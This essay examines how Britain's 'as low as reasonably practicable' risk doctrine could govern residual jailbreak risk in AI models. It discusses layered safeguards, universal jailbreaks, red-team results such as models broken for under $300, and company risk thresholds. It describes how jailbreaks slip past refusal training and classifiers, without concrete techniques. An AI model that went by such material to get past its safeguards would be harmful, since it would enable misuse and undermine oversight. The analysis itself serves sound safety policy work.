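# Tolerating Residual Jailbreak Risk: "As Low as Reasonably Practicable" Applied to AI Misuse

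## Why some jailbreak risk remains, and what it means to tolerate it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or checking who a user is. The companies that build the most capable models do not expect their safeguards to stop every jailbreak, but they release the models anyway because most users want help with harmless work. Someone therefore has to decide how much misuse risk to tolerate.

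For decades, British safety law has required operators of factories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforces this duty across most industries, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces it at nuclear sites. No regulator appears to have formally applied ALARP to a language model, so the case for applying it to jailbreaks rests on analogy.

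### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ most in breadth. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an early universal jailbreak of the original ChatGPT that worked on questions about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

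The AI company Anthropic uses a finer scale for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills that it released in June 2026. The model's safeguards deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer around the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a minor jailbreak usually unlocks only requests in that buffer. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and the company typically rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

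The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to danger. A model with fifty known minor jailbreaks may be safer than a model with one universal jailbreak. But the industry has no agreed scale for severity. In June 2026, when the seriousness of one reported jailbreak was in dispute, US export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

### Safeguards in layers

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard. In refusal training, they use human feedback and examples of past attacks to teach the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Staff and automated monitoring systems look for signs of misuse across many conversations over time and shut off the users responsible. Access checks determine who may use each version of the model.

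Fable 5 launched with all of these. When a classifier flags a request about hacking or biology, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company keeps all traffic for 30 days to trace attacks spread over many requests. It offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to organisations it has vetted. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a similar set of safeguards at OpenAI, whose systems may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement by automated and human review. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

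Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. If a request gets past refusal training, a classifier may still catch the model's answer. An attacker who gets past both may still leave evidence that a reviewer finds a week later.

How much stacking layers helps depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each miss one attack in a hundred. Together they miss one in ten thousand if their misses are unrelated, but still one in a hundred if they miss the same attacks. In nuclear plants, identical back-up components share any design fault, so engineers prefer back-ups designed by separate teams. Even this has limits for complex tasks. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) describes software experiments in which independent designers working on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. The same caution probably applies to AI safeguards.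 Refusal training and classifiers both learn from examples, often chosen by one company, so a request that fools one may well fool the other.

Most of the layers also work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, for anyone to download. Users can then run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring and can more easily remove its refusal training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

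### Why full robustness is out of reach for now

A model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from examples of each, then applies that boundary to new requests. CNAS says this is why jailbreaks persist. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model gets it right everywhere, and attackers can search for the places where it is wrong.

Developers need an example of an attack to train a model against it, so they tend to fix gaps after someone has found them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers keep finding new methods as developers patch the old ones. The success rate of attacks has fallen but remains fairly high.

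A more accurate boundary would not solve the whole problem, because the same request can come from someone with good or bad intentions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two of the many examples in biology. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash. Sophisticated attackers take advantage of this overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. No classifier, however accurate, can detect an intention that the text does not reveal. This is one reason developers have turned to access checks, which add information about the person.

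Developers can set the boundary on the cautious side, but this blocks more harmless requests. For a given classifier, moving the boundary to reduce false negatives (harmful requests it lets through) increases false positives (harmless requests it blocks), and vice versa. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate students, doctors and researchers, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. After the disputed jailbreak in June, it made a similar choice about hacking. Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

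This trade-off can improve over time. By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research requests (those useful for both good and harmful ends). That doesn't rule out that it misses slightly more of them than the old version did. Still, the update is decent evidence that part of the burden on harmless users came from a crude classifier, and that developers can reduce it with work.

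Nobody quoted here has proved that perfect robustness is unattainable. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, and says it aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse in cybersecurity without badly hurting defenders. A developer could refuse every question about computer security, but then the people who protect hospitals and banks would lose a useful tool.

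Both companies have an interest in lowering expectations, since requiring perfect safeguards would keep their products off the market. But CNAS, which sells no models, reaches much the same view, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and plainly harmful behaviour. None of them concludes that safeguards are futile, and some developers' safeguards are much stronger than others'. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it jailbroke two for under $300 each and failed to jailbreak the other two.

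### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The term is easier to understand using the distinction that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* draws between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause that harm, together with how bad the harm would be.

For a language model, the hazard is its ability to help with an attack. The residual risk depends on how likely someone is to find a working jailbreak, whether a malicious person uses it before the developer blocks it, and how much damage the model's help would allow. A developer can therefore lower the residual risk without preventing any more jailbreaks, for example by noticing them sooner.

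HSE also warns its staff not to believe that an ALARP risk will never lead to an accident. Harm will sometimes occur even when a company has done everything the law requires, and the only way to remove the risk entirely is to stop the activity. For an AI developer, that would mean withholding a model or withdrawing it.

### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

British regulators distinguish "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988 and revised them in 1992. In HSE's usage, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for certain benefits, confident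 that someone is controlling it properly, but they keep it under review and reduce it further where possible.

ONR still used the definition, almost word for word, in its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), and HSE, which is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, does not intend to change the framework's principles. A developer that tolerates jailbreak risk in HSE's sense has to keep testing the model, watching how people misuse it and looking for better safeguards for as long as the model is in use, rather than only publishing a safety assessment at release.

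The framework has three regions, which ONR draws as bands in a triangle, with risk rising from bottom to top. The regulator treats risks in the top band as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable" because they are negligible beside the other risks people run. HSE gives death by lightning, at about 1 in 10 million a year, as an example of a risk that people treat this way. Most nuclear activities fall in the tolerable region between the two. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could have major accidents, stresses that a risk in this region is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

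A duty holder, meaning the person or company that creates a risk and must by law control it, has to adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law can therefore require a company to spend more on a precaution than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify. This duty applies in all three regions. ONR uses the regions only to decide where to direct its attention, so a company with a low risk has no legal excuse for skipping a cheap improvement.

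Two differences weaken the analogy with jailbreaks. First, nobody has agreed where the lines between the regions would fall for AI misuse, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' own safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power. Second, a person trying to jailbreak a model is an "intelligent adversary", the kind of threat that leads ONR not to use its risk framework for security decisions, because such adversaries plan deliberately and their actions are hard to estimate numerically. This is a stronger objection to the three regions, which need at least a rough idea of how large the risk is, than to the test of gross disproportion, which regulators often apply by judgement and by comparison with established good practice, without calculating a probability.

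People disagree about whether ALARP is the right rule for jailbreaks, and one case illustrates the main alternatives. Suppose a developer learns of a universal jailbreak in biology that it can close only by blocking nearly all biology questions.

- **Reduce the risk until further cost is grossly disproportionate.** Under ALARP the developer must block the questions unless it can show that the loss to students, doctors and researchers would be grossly out of proportion to the risk removed.
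- **Set limits that cost cannot override.** If the remaining risk lies above a fixed line, the developer must close the gap or withdraw the model, whatever the loss. This position has roots in the British system too: for the more serious risks, HSE wrote of basic standards that employers must meet "at all costs", even if doing so puts them out of business.
- **Count only added risk.** The developer compares the jailbroken model with what an attacker could already get from other models and existing tools, and answers only for the difference. Researchers call that difference marginal risk, and Anthropic has proposed a similar measure, "capability gain", as one of four criteria for scoring how severe a jailbreak is.

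## The case for ALARP: reduce the risk until further cost is grossly disproportionate

British courts and inspectors have applied the gross disproportion test since 1949, mostly to mines, factories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. They have since developed rules about what a company may count on each side of the comparison, and the case for applying the test to jailbreaks depends heavily on those rules.

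### Weighing risk against sacrifice

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The mine's owner had a duty to do what was "reasonably practicable", which the Court of Appeal called "a narrower term than 'physically possible'" in a passage that HSE quotes to its staff. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has done enough only if it can show that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

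The owner has to do this weighing before any accident happens, so neither a collapse nor a roof that holds proves whether the owner obeyed the law.

*Edwards* also puts the burden of proof on the company, so it has to take a precaution unless it has enough evidence to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE says that spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

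### Good practice first, then every further option

In most cases an inspector compares the company's precautions with relevant good practice, and nobody calculates anything. Relevant good practice means the established measures that the regulator expects to see in similar circumstances. HSE decides what counts as good practice after discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. "Good" here means good enough. ONR, the nuclear regulator, explains in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that best practice goes beyond what the law requires. HSE likewise warns its staff that a standard does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it.

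No statute mentions good practice, and ONR describes it as a concept of regulatory policy. A company may use a different method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well. But a court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive, and official codes of practice carry the most weight. ONR restated much of this in a new policy in 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the policy also tells inspectors where they may look for good practice.

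For a new or complicated hazard, following good practice is only the first step. ONR summarizes the rest in two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it?

To answer the first question, the company lists its further options, including partial measures and combinations, starting with the safest. Where possible, ONR wants it to remove a hazard rather than reduce it, and to reduce it rather than merely control it. For example, a plant might replace a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn. To answer the second question, the company must justify each rejection. It must adopt every reasonably practicable option, so it cannot stop at a cheap measure that is good value if a safer, more expensive one also passes the test.

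ALARP does not require a company to add every possible barrier. HSE tells its inspectors not to ask for them all, because they can require a barrier only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### How large a disproportion is gross?

When a company does use numbers, it converts both sides of the scale into money. The benefit of a measure is the harm it can be expected to prevent: the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do and the number of years the measure will last. The company may refuse the measure only if

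**cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor**

With a disproportion factor of 3, for instance, a company must adopt a measure that prevents £1 million of expected harm unless the measure costs more than £3 million.

No law fixes the factor. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance. It relies instead on rules of thumb, the best known of which come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. There John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high risks to the public. ONR still cites these figures.

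HSE's hazardous installations division (HID) later tied the factor to the three regions of risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* put it at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for risks close to the broadly acceptable region, and at 10 or more at the boundary with intolerable risk. Inspectors used their judgement in between. HSE has since withdrawn this note and names no replacement on the page. Its general cost-benefit guidance, the nearest thing to a replacement, is still available but mentions only that HID uses "similar rules of thumb" to those from Sizewell B. The numbers are best read as regulators' working practice, which a court could depart from.

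The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE guidance held by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, contains a worked example about a chemical plant with a 25-year life. A process at the plant has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year.

| Harm if the plant explodes | Value of preventing each case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
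| 40 major injuries | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| 200 minor injuries | £11,000 | £550 |
| **Total** | | **£8,200** |

Because an explosion would be so serious, HSE multiplies the total by 10, which it regards as about the highest factor likely to apply. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

Even with a tenfold bias towards safety, this sum is far smaller than the £32.8 million of harm the explosion would do on the same values. That is because the chance that the explosion will ever happen is only about 1 in 4,000. The sum also depends on how accurate that estimate is. If the explosion were ten times as likely, the company might have to spend £820,000. HID's withdrawn note acknowledged that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

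### Limits on the calculation

These calculations are fragile, so it makes sense that regulators restrict their use. A company cannot make a cost-benefit analysis its only argument, or use one to undercut good practice, justify an intolerable risk or excuse poor engineering. In most cases, ONR does not expect a company to provide one.

Rules also govern which costs a company may count. It may include the cost of installing and running a measure, of training, and of any production lost as a result. It must subtract any savings, and it may not count the extra cost of a deluxe version of the measure. If it could do the work during a planned shutdown, it cannot claim the full cost of stopping production. According to the draft checklist, it may count only its own costs, not those that fall on others, such as members of the public.

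ONR holds every duty holder to the same standard, regardless of its size or whether it can afford the measure. Otherwise, a struggling company could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one.

The duty continues after the first assessment, so a measure that was once too expensive may become reasonably practicable as technology changes. HSE accepts, however, that bringing an old plant fully up to modern standards may cost too much, in which case the owner should look for partial upgrades. It also allows a company to relax its controls if good evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people thought.

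### When precaution takes over

When the estimates are too uncertain to settle whether a measure is required, the British approach is to count the uncertainty against the company. Suppose a measure costs 20 times its estimated benefit and the disproportion factor is 10, so the cost is double the limit. If the company's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, this is not a compelling case for refusing the measure under the draft checklist, unless the company has already used the most cautious figures. By the same logic, a company whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten would need to show a cost of about 100 times the benefit.

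HID's note went further and set out when inspectors should invoke the precautionary principle. They needed good reason to believe that many people might be seriously harmed, even if the chance was remote. Either evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would come about could provide that reason. The science also had to be so uncertain that nobody could confidently rule out a safety measure by comparing its costs and benefits. Elsewhere in the note, HID wrote that when uncertainty is large, or the worst case could harm many people at once, a company should adopt measures that look reasonable on their face.

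HSE has withdrawn the note, but HID took the principle from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the general statement of how HSE makes decisions, which HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* still listed in late 2025. Under this precautionary rule, the regulator does not have to prove that a measure's benefit is large, but the measure still has to look reasonable, so not every conceivable safeguard is compulsory.

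### Carrying the test over to jailbreaks

The argument for applying ALARP to AI is that developers cannot reduce the risk of jailbreaks to zero, so they need a way to decide when they have done enough. They could always train another classifier or test for another month. A developer told to make its model as safe as possible could therefore never stop, short of withdrawing the model. But if it only has to adopt measures that are worth their cost, it may stop too early, because it has a commercial interest in believing that the risk is small. Under ALARP, the developer can stop once the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove, and it has to defend its decision to go no further.

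Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino made part of this argument in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The European Commission's draft would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable, especially if read narrowly. (The final law requires reduction "as far as technically feasible".) They preferred a reasonableness standard that lets developers weigh costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. Their argument supports taking cost into account, but it doesn't show that the balance should favour safety as heavily as it does in Britain.

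In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung think companies should state how much risk would be too much. For now, though, they would have companies base most decisions on what a model can do, because estimates of risk are so unreliable. Unreliable estimates are a problem for any rule that depends on a number, but less so for ALARP, which inspectors often apply by judgement.

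The main elements of the test have fairly natural counterparts in AI:

| Element | At a chemical plant | For jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | The company that runs the plant | The developer, at least while it runs the model itself |
| Hazard | A process that could explode | A model's ability to help with an attack |
| Good practice | Codes and standards that the regulator recognises | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access checks, though no regulator has recognised them for this purpose |
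| Further measure | A new valve or a safer chemical | A stricter classifier, longer testing or a narrower release |
| Sacrifice | Money, time, trouble and lost production | Engineering time, computing power, delay and lost sales |

The developer is the obvious duty holder because British safety law makes those who create a risk responsible for managing it. The developer would still be responsible if a stranger did the jailbreaking. ONR expects companies to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks from outside their business if they can do something about them, and attempts to jailbreak a popular model are easy to foresee. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its chances to add safeguards later, so it would have to do nearly all of the weighing of risk against cost before release.

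Good practice is harder to transfer to AI. Leading developers use many of the same safeguards, but nobody with HSE's authority has decided which of them are good enough. Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, for example, but that alone would not require its competitors to do the same. HSE has a procedure for new technology that lacks established good practice. The company follows whatever good practice exists as far as it can, then looks for further measures, which it is presumed to adopt. AI developers would usually have to follow this more demanding procedure.

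The term "sacrifice" fits AI misuse worst. When a classifier wrongly blocks a doctor's question, the doctor bears much of the loss. But a company may count only its own costs under the rule, so the developer could include the subscription it loses if the doctor leaves, but not the doctor's wasted afternoon. A strict British inspector would therefore not accept losses to students, doctors and researchers as a reason to leave biology questions unblocked.

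Part of this loss could still count as a risk in the calculation. If a measure moves risk from one group to another, HID's note required the company to subtract the added risk from the measure's benefit, to the extent that the company controls that risk. For example, blocking questions about computer security might make hospitals easier to hack, and a developer could argue that this reduces the block's benefit. ONR also expects companies to consider whether a safety device could create new dangers by going off when it shouldn't, which is much like a false positive. But neither rule covers losses that create no danger, such as a student learning less.

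The nuclear industry has a similar problem. Nuclear power can replace gas and so reduce carbon emissions, but ONR cannot count this in a company's favour when it judges whether a risk is ALARP. The government plans to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security when carrying out its functions. A government that adopted ALARP for AI would need to decide whether to count a model's value to its users. It would probably have to count at least some of it. Otherwise, a developer would have to add a safeguard that cost it little but made the model useless to thousands of doctors.

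### Is "gross" too vague?

Critics of ALARP argue that nobody knows what "gross" means, so cautious companies and inspectors keep adding precautions. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) makes this complaint about nuclear power. It comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group that the British government set up under the economist John Fingleton. The Taskforce found that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks for negligible benefit. It blamed a lack of clear direction about proportionality and a culture of risk aversion among both regulators and companies.

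One of its main examples is ONR's benchmark for the public's radiation exposure from a nuclear site in normal operation, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Inspectors are supposed to use the benchmark to decide when to stop pressing for improvements, but the Taskforce says inspectors and companies treat it as a goal. Nuclear regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because they had found radiation to be more dangerous.

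This is good evidence that a safety system can become too strict, but weaker evidence that the word "gross" was the cause. The target was a precise number that people followed too rigidly, so replacing a vague test with fixed numbers could create the same problem.

As Nail (2025) explains in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, the Taskforce nevertheless recommended changing the legal test from whether a measure is grossly disproportionate to whether it is proportionate. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a nearly identical change. He also quotes a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court describing the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". So ALARP's tilt towards safety, its main attraction for AI, is disputed in Britain.

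The UK government has been more cautious about the wording. In March, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry while keeping the same level of protection. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. But at the end of September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some of the promised work on defining risk was more than 90 days late.

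Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex think the reforms are a mistake. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), they argue that the government's drive to deregulate nuclear power relies on assumptions rather than evidence and downplays the safety risks.

A milder reply to the Taskforce is that people have been misapplying ALARP and could apply it better without changing the law. The UK government took this line in *Ways of Working* (2025), principles it drew up with regulators and the nuclear industry. The principles state that companies need not eliminate risk at any cost, and suggest that they can stop gathering evidence sooner when any remaining harm would be hard to distinguish from the risks of everyday life. That would be sensible advice for minor AI jailbreaks that unlock only harmless answers, but it would help much less with a universal jailbreak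 in biology, where the worry is a rare catastrophe.

Vagueness is also unlikely to push AI developers towards too much caution. Nuclear companies answer to a powerful regulator and, according to the Taskforce, are often reluctant to argue with it. AI developers compete to release models quickly, and no regulator checks whether their jailbreak risk is ALARP. If they applied the test to themselves, they could call almost any inconvenient cost grossly disproportionate. To prevent this, someone else would have to set the disproportion factor and review the developers' reasons, as HSE and ONR do for industry.

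Even a vague test can settle the easier cases. Two of the four models that FAR.AI tested withstood its attacks, so their developers could evidently afford stronger safeguards. The other developers would find it hard to argue that the cost of better safeguards was grossly disproportionate, unless they could point to a relevant difference between the models. The comparison alone would not prove that they had broken an ALARP duty, since HSE does not treat the practice of a few companies as binding.

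### Accidents and deliberate attacks

ALARP was developed to manage the risk of accidents. Jailbreaking is different because attackers look for the weakest point in a model's defenses and change their methods when developers add a safeguard. Past failures are therefore a poor guide to future ones, and the benefit of any single safeguard is hard to estimate.

Suppose attackers know five equally easy ways to jailbreak a model. Blocking one achieves almost nothing, because attackers will use the other four. A developer that weighed each fix separately could therefore reject all five on the ground that each one's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, even though blocking all five might greatly reduce the risk. Regulators partly address this problem by expecting companies to consider combinations of measures as well as individual ones. A developer would have to assess the five fixes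 together, though it would still have to guess how quickly attackers would find a sixth jailbreak.

ONR regulates both the safety of nuclear sites and their security against attack, so its practice offers some guidance. Its ALARP guide is mainly for safety, and ONR does not use its three regions of risk for security decisions. But the guide says that relevant good practice can extend to security duties, where the law sets a goal and leaves the company to choose how to meet it. It does not say the same about weighing cost against risk. The guide therefore provides some precedent for using part of the ALARP approach against deliberate attackers, but not all of it.

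Supporters of ALARP can reply that jailbreaking is easier to study than sabotage at a nuclear power station. Attempts are common, and developers can pay skilled testers to make more. Developers can measure how often an attack works, how long it takes to find and what it costs. These figures measure how hard a model is to misuse and how much harder a new safeguard makes it, but not how many people want to build a biological weapon or how many of them would succeed with a model's help. A developer might be able to estimate those missing numbers from experience for ordinary fraud or minor hacking, but probably not for the worst kinds of misuse.

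HSE's precaution rule would matter most here. A jailbroken model that helps someone cause an epidemic is a plausible route to serious harm, and the probability is too uncertain to justify rejecting a promising safeguard on a cost-benefit calculation. Under the rule, the developer would have to adopt safeguards that look reasonable, even without proof that attackers would otherwise succeed. ALARP would then work mainly through its burden of proof and its list of further options, and the disproportion factor would matter little. But a developer that cannot estimate the risk also cannot show that the risk is below the intolerable region, and adopting every reasonable safeguard would not prove that the model was safe enough to release.

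## The case for limits that cost cannot override

A developer can adopt every safeguard that is worth its cost and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. People who favour fixed limits therefore hold that the remaining risk can be large enough to rule out a release, however much the developer or the model's users would lose.

The case is partly moral, because most of the people who would die in an epidemic started with a model's help never agreed to run that risk. A cost test puts a price on exposing them to it, and that price can be low. Suppose a jailbroken model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, or £125 million at the £1.25 million per death in HSE's draft checklist. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer could refuse to withdraw the model if doing so would cost it more than £1.25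 billion a year. Many people would object to this even if they accepted every number in the calculation. British regulators do not let companies use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk, but nobody has decided where intolerable risk begins for AI misuse.

The other argument for fixed limits is that the developer estimates both the risk and the cost of safeguards, and earns money if the release goes ahead. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who support weighing costs, concede that commercial AI providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs. They give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it was willing to take so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. Under a fixed limit, a company could still understate the risk, but it could no longer argue that compliance was too expensive.

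Supporters of fixed limits disagree about what form the limits should take. Some want a ceiling on risk, some want developers to do everything technically feasible, and some want developers to withhold dangerous capabilities until they have proved that the safeguards work.

### A ceiling on risk

Koessler and colleagues point out in their paper on risk thresholds that ALARP already includes a ceiling on risk. HSE's 1992 guidance set a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial hazard. Someone who supports ALARP can therefore support a ceiling for AI too, although setting one is hard.

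At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The European Union and 27 countries declared that they intended to define such thresholds too.

The results so far are thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies that twelve companies published after the summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A complete limit gives both a level of harm and a probability, such as less than a 1% chance a year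 of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve gave one, although several described the harm:

| Company | Harm the company describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | A probability |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | A probability |
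| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | A probability |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A probability, and a definition of "severe" |

An outsider cannot tell from any of these whether a company would stop a release over a 1 in 100 chance of disaster or a 1 in a million chance. The companies were no more precise about jailbreaks. When Stelling and colleagues scored them on whether they set measurable standards for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, no company received a score above 10%.

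Some policies also became looser. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it dropped the commitment from its August version. Google DeepMind had defined one of its danger levels partly by a model's ability to double the recent pace of AI research, then removed the figure. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They only assessed published documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. Still, the changes are some evidence that companies drift towards permission. They also count against relying on ceilings that companies write for themselves, because a ceiling that a company can rewrite gives the public little protection from that company's incentives.

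The numbers are missing for a respectable reason, which is that risk is very hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much, from capability thresholds, which define which model capabilities require further safeguards. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but given the difficulty of estimating risk, they think companies should use them mainly to choose capability thresholds. They also think regulators ultimately have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is too much.

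Even an unreliable risk threshold has some value. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without one still decides how much risk is acceptable, but implicitly, through its choice of safeguards, so outsiders cannot easily challenge the decision or notice when standards slip.

Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they are only a proxy for risk. Two models may be equally good at virology and cross the same capability threshold, but if skilled testers broke one model's safeguards for under $300 and could not break the other's, the first model is much riskier. The risk from a model can also rise while its capabilities stay the same, for example if attackers become more skilled or jailbreaks become cheaper. Ten of the twelve companies made little or no commitment to track such changes.

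Researchers have tried to fill the gap. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, urge companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for better data. They recommend specific thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose categories based on expected harm. A company would have to set its response to each category before it had a finished model waiting for release.

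These proposals have not produced agreement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, and warned that some new AI safety practices may undermine established methods of managing risk.

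The European Union has come closest to imposing a limit on risk, though it lets companies set the level. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. As the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers may comply in another way, but the Act has been enforceable since August 2026.

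A company that signs the Code commits to "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The company must set criteria for acceptable risk, explain why they are adequate, and go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks meet them. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, or restrict or withdraw the model. It must also leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards, including through jailbreaks.

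This test has no exception for a company that finds it too expensive to make the risks acceptable. But the company writes the criteria, and the Code asks for measurable tiers based on capabilities, not for a maximum probability of harm. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives an example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One tier for hacking begins when a model can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR says it does not believe its example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

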